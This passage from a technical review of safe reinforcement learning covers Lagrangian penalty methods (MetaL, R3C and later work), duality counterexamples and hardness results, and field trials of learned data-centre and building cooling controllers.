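Calian and colleagues explain the behaviour differently. They compare two cart-pole runs with β = 0.115. The threshold can be met in the run with a safety coefficient of 0.3, but not in the one with 0.05. In the feasible run, they say, the large gap C − β first raises m, and the step size drops once the gap closes. In the infeasible run, the gap stays large, m falls, and the exponential soon shrinks the step size almost to zero. The agent then maximizes its return with λ nearly fixed.

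The exponential explains why λ stays put, since eᵐ also scales the updates of m. But a large positive gap cannot explain both a rise and a fall in m, because it affects only the size of the change. The TD error, δ, could explain both. Early in training, returns are improving and the critic's estimates may lag behind them, which would make δ positive. When λ keeps rising, the critic still reflects earlier, lower values of λ and overestimates the value of violating steps, so δ would turn negative. The paper does not report the sign of δ in these runs, so this is a conjecture.

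The team chose to minimize the critic's error based on experiments. Minimizing the actor's loss gave the worst results, and minimizing the two combined did nearly as well as minimizing the critic's error alone. They reason that D4PG needs an accurate critic to learn a good policy, and that λ affects how accurate the critic can be.

### Results

Calian and colleagues tested each method on the suite's four domains with one constraint per domain, four safety coefficients (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and three thresholds. The constraint limited the pole's speed near upright for the cart-pole, joint speeds for the walker, and joint angles for the other two. With eight random seeds, each method had 384 training runs of 20,000 episodes. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a maximum return of 1,000. MetaL and reward-constrained D4PG started with λ = 0, and other agents kept λ fixed.

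The paper describes β as the average number of violations allowed per episode, but its values are all below 1, and the results are consistent with β being the share of steps with a violation. On the humanoid, plain D4PG exceeds the threshold by 0.62 on average. Adding the average threshold of 0.378 gives 0.998, or a violation at practically every step.

The main measure is the penalized return, which is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot. These are the averages over all settings:

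| Method | Return | Overshoot | Penalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
| D4PG, no constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Reward-constrained D4PG | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed λ = 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed λ = 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |

MetaL has half the overshoot of plain D4PG, with less than 1% lower return. At the highest safety coefficient and the largest thresholds, where the constraints can be met, it performs about as well as reward-constrained D4PG. Its penalized return is higher than every other method's by a statistically significant margin.

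However, the ranking depends on the weight of 1,000. Based on the rounded figures, MetaL ranks first for any weight between about 26 and about 3,400, plain D4PG ranks first below that range, and a fixed λ of 1 ranks first above it. At a weight of 1,000, each violating step beyond the threshold subtracts as much as the highest reward for one step. The fixed λ of 1 is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks a violation is as bad as losing more than about 3.4 steps of perfect performance. The range is wide enough to make MetaL a reasonable default, but a violation that damages a gearbox could easily warrant a weight above it.

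The results by domain show where the lead comes from (penalized returns):

| Domain | MetaL | Fixed λ = 0.1 | Fixed λ = 1 | Reward-constrained D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 657 | 649 | 163 | 504 |
| Humanoid | 383 | 258 | 196 | −170 |
| Quadruped | 828 | 818 | 837 | 773 |
| Walker | 843 | 840 | 851 | 807 |

A designer who picked the better fixed λ for each domain would average 649, against 678 for MetaL, and the humanoid accounts for the whole difference. On the other three domains, the tuned λ is ahead by about 3 points. MetaL's practical advantage is mostly that it doesn't require finding a good fixed λ for each domain.

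The agent with λ fixed at 1 does surprisingly badly on the cart-pole. It earns 163 points with no overshoot, while MetaL earns 853 with an overshoot of 0.20. Without discounting, MetaL's policy would score at least 560 under the shaped reward that the λ = 1 agent was trained on, so that agent missed a policy that was much better by this measure. It may have learned early that swinging the pole leads to penalties, whereas MetaL starts with λ at 0 and can learn the task first. Raising λ from 0 to 1 on a fixed schedule would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

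Another possible problem is the range of the critic. According to the paper's list of settings, all variants of D4PG used a critic that covers returns from −150 to 150. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty weight of λ, an agent that collects full reward but violates the constraint at every step has a discounted return of 100 − 100λ, which reaches −150 at λ = 2.5. Above that value, the critic can't represent the difference between bad policies and worse ones. This could explain why, on the humanoid, a fixed λ of 100 produced more overshoot than a fixed λ of 1 (0.62 against 0.47) and almost no return. Reward-constrained D4PG would have the same problem, because its λ can grow without limit on an infeasible task. On the humanoid it had the same overshoot as MetaL, 0.47, but a return of 295 instead of 857. Part of that shortfall may therefore come from the critic's settings and not from the constraint.

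MetaL still required choosing a step size, since its performance varied with the initial value of α. But even with the worst initial value, it did about as well as reward-constrained D4PG did with the best one. The paper also presents MeSh, in which a network learns to scale and shift the penalty at each step, but MeSh performed worse than MetaL.

### Later work on the multiplier

Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, applied meta-gradients to the threshold itself. Their algorithm starts with the loosest possible threshold and adjusts it according to the current policy's estimated return and risk. Results were mixed across five simulated tasks. When a mobile robot had to close a drawer, the algorithm had an average return of 63 and violations in 20% of episodes, while a version with a fixed threshold had an average return of 2 and violations in 69%. On a humanoid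 task, the fixed threshold was better on both measures. The team also trained a real robot arm to pour coffee. An automatic threshold saves tuning, but designers can no longer use the threshold to state a preference, which was their only way to do so in MetaL.

Most other work has changed how λ is updated. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel pointed out that the usual update responds only to the sum of past violations, so it overshoots and oscillates. They added terms for the current violation and for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further, with an update that continuously estimates and compensates for disturbances in training.

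None of these rules is clearly best. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,480 agents on eight simulated tasks, comparing the ordinary update with Stooke's and with fixed multipliers. The best method varied with the task and the cost limit. On a four-legged running task with a limit of 25, Stooke's rule kept the average cost within the limit (18.6), while the ordinary update slightly exceeded it (27.8). At a limit of 400, both stayed within it and the ordinary update got more reward. Results also varied a lot between seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual agents that break it. The comparison used only one setting of Stooke's rule, without the term for the rate of change. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits. MetaL's evaluation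 used three thresholds per domain, although its main table averages over them.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs no step size for λ because it computes λ directly from each batch of episodes. Without smoothing, the best λ for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum when the cost exceeds the limit. The method adds terms that make λ rise gradually, so that it can start rising before the agent exceeds the limit, and finds the best λ by a short numerical search. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the cost limits. Its bound on violations assumes that some policy keeps the cost below the limit by some margin, so it doesn't cover the infeasible tasks for which Calian and colleagues designed MetaL.

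*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) addresses tasks whose constraints may be impossible to meet, for agents that learn by copying demonstrations. It notes that earlier work on imitation learning lacks a general convergence theory for infeasible problems, and that learning the constraints from data may make infeasibility more likely.

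A simpler way to handle a penalty weight λ that keeps rising is to cap it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explicit rule for choosing the cap. It tests eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment and sets the cap at the largest weight up to which the average return stays above 75% of its value at λ = 0. The resulting caps ranged from 1 to 30. The 75% threshold is arbitrary and the rule requires extra runs, but it makes explicit how much return the designer will give up for fewer violations. A similar cap would be a sensible addition for MetaL users who care about that trade-off.

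Developers of language models use the same kind of multiplier. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model scores how helpful a reply is, another scores how harmful it is, and λ sets how much weight harm gets. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that this method constrains only the expected cost, and that training the two scoring models and the language model takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead applies the constraint when the model generates a reply, which reduces the problem to a search for a single number, λ. For agents that work under a spending budget, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each budget and raises it when the agent exceeds that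 budget more often than a target rate.

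## 2020 to 2026: robustness and constraints together, and trials on real equipment

Robust MPO trains a controller to work on altered machines but sets no limits on its behavior. MetaL trains a controller to stay within limits, but only in the simulator where it trains. A walking robot that keeps its joint speeds within bounds there may exceed them if its legs are slightly longer. In October 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues, without Hester, published a method that trains for both problems at once.

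They first checked how much the two problems interact. They trained reward-constrained D4PG on ten tasks until it met its constraints, froze the policy, and ran it on altered versions of each machine. As the alterations grew, the return fell and the overshoot rose.

### Two worst cases in one target

The combined problem is to

maximize [min over p in P of J_p(π)] subject to [max over p′ in P of C_p′(π)] ≤ β

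where J_p and C_p′ are the expected return and cost under the dynamics p and p′. Mankowitz and colleagues call this objective R3C, for "robust return, robust constraint". A second objective, RC, takes the return from the nominal environment and only the cost from the worst case. It suits machines whose alterations affect the limit more than the task. The abbreviation is confusing, because RC-D4PG means robust-constraint D4PG in this paper and reward-constrained D4PG in the MetaL paper. Here the reward-constrained agent is C-D4PG.

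As in robust MPO, the agent acts in the nominal environment, and each step also branches into the altered simulators. One critic learns the worst-case return V and another learns the worst-case cost V_C. The combined target is

r − λc + γ · (smallest V(s′ᵢ) − λ · largest V_C(s′ᵢ))

Suppose that λ is 2 and that three simulators lead to next states with returns of 90, 70 and 40 and costs of 5, 12 and 9. Return minus twice the cost is then 80, 46 and 22. R3C combines the lowest return with the highest cost and gets 40 − 24 = 16, which is lower than all three values. The agent is therefore guarding against a combination that none of the simulators has, the third's return with the second's cost. RC would get 90 − 24 = 66.

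It makes sense to keep the two worst cases separate, because the limit should hold on every machine, including those with a high return. But their sum then no longer describes any single machine, which turned out to matter for the theory.

The multiplier λ follows the usual update, but with an estimate of the worst-case cost instead of the measured cost. λ rises as long as that estimate exceeds β, even if the agent meets the limit in the nominal environment. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the two critics converge when the policy and λ stay fixed, but the proof doesn't cover training, in which both change.

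### Results on altered machines

They tested the method on six tasks from the Real-World RL suite, with five random seeds each. Three tasks use the cart-pole, with changes to the cart's friction, the friction of the pole's joint, or the pole's mass. Two use the walker, with longer torsos or different thighs, and one uses the quadruped, with longer shins. Each task has one constraint, and they chose thresholds that the agent can meet while still doing the task. The robust agents trained with three values of the altered property, and the tests used nine or ten others.

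These are the averages over all tasks and test machines. DMPO is a version of MPO whose critic predicts a distribution of returns, and the penalized return again subtracts 1,000 times the overshoot:

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Penalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-D4PG (not robust) | 673 | 0.18 | 491 |
| R-D4PG (robust return only) | 708 | 0.17 | 542 |
| RC-D4PG (robust constraint only) | 684 | 0.11 | 579 |
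| SR3C-D4PG (soft-robust return, robust constraint) | 723 | 0.12 | 601 |
| R3C-D4PG (both robust) | 734 | 0.10 | 635 |
| C-DMPO (not robust) | 599 | 0.19 | 411 |
| R-DMPO (robust return only) | 686 | 0.19 | 500 |
| RC-DMPO (robust constraint only) | 674 | 0.12 | 556 |
| R3C-DMPO (both robust) | 752 | 0.10 | 653 |

Robust training for the return alone barely changes the overshoot. Making the constraint robust cuts the overshoot by more than a third, and R3C cuts it by nearly half. The pattern is the same with both base algorithms. This makes it more convincing than the individual gaps in return, because the returns have error margins of 57 to 93 points. The soft-robust variant did well on average but performed worse under the largest alterations.

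However, the robust agents do not reliably meet the limit. The threshold is 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks, so an average overshoot of 0.10 means that they still exceed it by a wide margin on some machines. Some of the tests are extreme, with 39 of the 55 test values outside the training range and the longest quadruped shin nearly five times the nominal length. In all six tasks, the nominal value is at one end of the training range, and most test values are toward or beyond the other end. This arrangement favours the robust agents, as it did in the earlier robustness paper. The comparison also omits the natural alternative, a constrained agent trained with domain randomization.

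In the walker task with altered thighs, the robust agents had the opposite problem. Their violations stayed far below the threshold in both the nominal environment and on a test machine, and Mankowitz and colleagues warn that such policies may be overly conservative. In this task, λ quickly fell to zero for the non-robust agents but stayed above zero for the robust ones, even though they were meeting the limit in the environment where they acted. The researchers explain that the agent sees only single steps from the altered simulators, never whole episodes, so it may still be violating the constraint in those simulators. Rectangularity probably also makes the policies more conservative, as it does in robust MPO.

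### Whether any price can work

Lagrangian methods assume that, with the right multiplier λ, the best policy for the penalized problem is also the best policy within the limit. The original problem maximizes the score over policies, with λ set to its worst value for each policy, while the algorithms look for the λ that minimizes the best achievable score. Strong duality means that the two values are equal, which is true in an ordinary constrained decision process if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The argument relies on having only one set of dynamics, so that return minus λ times cost is the return for a single reward, r − λc. It fails for R3C, which takes the return and the cost from different dynamics.

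Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, proved that strong duality can fail. Their counterexample has two states and one uncertain probability. It is like a machine that earns 1 per step while running and 0 during maintenance, which lasts one step. While the machine runs, the controller can request maintenance, and the request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discounted amount of maintenance must reach a minimum even in the worst case.

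Their formulas with γ = 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1 give these values. (The paper's own illustration uses a minimum of 1, which no policy in the example can reach.)

| How often the controller requests maintenance | Worst-case return | Worst-case maintenance | Return + 2.45 × maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 42% of running steps | 1.73 | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 | 2.00 |

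The correct policy is the one in the middle row, but no value of λ, the weight on each unit of maintenance, makes it the best. When λ is below about 2.45, the controller should never request maintenance, and when λ is above that, it should always request it. An algorithm that adjusts λ could swing between these two extremes. If the success probability were known, return and maintenance would always add up to 2, so all policies, including the correct one, would tie for best at λ = 1.

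In this example, a controller can solve the problem by choosing at random at the start of each episode, following "always" with 45% probability and "never" otherwise. It then meets the minimum and earns 1.75 on average. The failure therefore depends on which policies are allowed, and Ma and colleagues mention an earlier proof of strong duality for a different class of policies. They also point out that a duality gap does not rule out convergence to a good policy. The counterexample removes a theoretical guarantee for R3C but does not contradict its experimental results.

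A second difficulty remains even with the right λ. According to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025), robust value iteration, the standard step-by-step method for worst-case problems, cannot find the best policy for the λ-weighted objective. Following the gradient can also fail. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem with only two possible dynamics in which the gradients for the objective and the constraint cancel at a poor policy, so learning stops there.

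They proposed avoiding the sum altogether. In the epigraph form, the algorithm picks a target y for the worst-case objective cost (a cost to minimize, in place of a return) and searches for a policy that minimizes

max(objective cost − y, constraint violation)

At each step, the algorithm reduces the larger of the two. If it can bring both to zero or below, the target is achievable and it tries a lower one. The paper's main result was that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but according to an erratum, this result is incorrect. The search for a policy can also get stuck.

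Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made the correction in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. They also proved that deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard when there are several constraints, each on an expected discounted cost under its own worst dynamics. The result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, a finite and rectangular uncertainty set, and policies that may randomize but depend only on the current state. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every such case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

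They prove a similar result for approximate solutions. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and any fixed γ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose largest worst-case total is within ε of the lowest achievable, for any

ε < γ² / (2(2 − γ))

At γ = 0.99 this bound is about 0.49, while total costs can reach 100. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a less accurate answer, say within 1 or 2, is easy to find. The proof also uses many constraints, whereas R3C has one. Checking whether a single constraint can be met is an ordinary robust problem, and it is tractable when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

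Newer algorithms drop the multiplier. Ma and colleagues' algorithm reduces the constraint violation whenever it exceeds a tolerance, and otherwise improves the return. It keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. Its guarantee includes an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the guarantee is weakest when the machines differ most. They tested it on a small grid world and a simulated car on a hill. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) uses a modified penalty that allows for different worst cases, and proves that the average loss of reward and the average violation shrink toward zero as learning continues.

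### Cooling Google's data centres

Cooling plants must stay within important limits, and their equipment wears, so they are an obvious application for this research. Hester, whose team worked on cooling Google's data centres, is one of six inventors on a 2018 patent application for controlling data centres with neural networks.

Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions that it has low confidence in or that would break the operators' constraints. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again against its own limits. If a violation still occurs, control passes automatically to a neutral state.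 The older rules remain available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time. These safeguards work on each action, as the 2018 safety layer does, and do not depend on a learned penalty for violations.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The baseline is the data centres' own past performance, so other changes could account for part of the gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out that it uses ordinary predictive control.

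### Two buildings with Trane

The 2022 trials on commercial buildings are better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two sites, run with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a university plant that cools several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The paper's authors include Mankowitz and Paduraru, who had both co-written the R3C paper, but not Hester.

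Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller, BCOOLER, and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. It stayed within its limits about as often as Trane's controller. Its savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, so a three-month trial between seasons may not predict the savings over a full year. However, Trane's controller had been tuned for the trial, which probably made it harder to beat than a typical one.

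BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would later show. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 actions that meet the first group. Several neural networks then predict the energy use and the constrained sensor values for each one. BCOOLER keeps an action only if

average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

If the networks' predictions of the peak average 44 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at α = 2 the action counts as reaching 45 degrees. BCOOLER usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar allowance for uncertainty, but occasionally explores.

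Luo and colleagues' method is closer to the safety layer than to robust MPO, MetaL or R3C, none of which they used. They had no accurate simulator of the plant, let alone several that could start from the same state. They found it very hard to get penalty values for violations from the people running the buildings, and they doubted that a policy network could satisfy so many constraints without careful tuning. Many of the limits also apply to the highest or lowest sensor reading, not to a total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that strong duality can fail for limits on a peak, even when some policy meets them by a margin.

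The problems that motivated the earlier papers came up again. Sometimes the constraints ruled out every action. MetaL would have traded violations against return, but the engineers found the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to relax them. The equipment also changed as heat exchangers got dirty and sensors drifted. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on the newest data instead of preparing for a worst case.

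The old controller's records were of little use for training because its actions varied so little that the networks learned to predict from the state alone. The team eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although it had about ten times as much from the old controller. A safety layer fitted to records with so little variation in actions would have the same problem.

### Newer trials

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in a working data centre that saved 14 to 21% of energy with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports on a trial that began in July 2026. The system in that trial predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling, but the report does not mention reinforcement learning.

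Lagrange multipliers may already have been used in controlling a real building. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes learned controllers that took over the heating and cooling of a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe in 2020, after training in a simulated copy. One of the review's real-world cases, apparently this one, uses Lagrangian relaxation to enforce its constraints. None of these accounts mentions robust MPO, MetaL or R3C, and there seems to be no public report of any of the three controlling real equipment, though a company could use one without publishing it.
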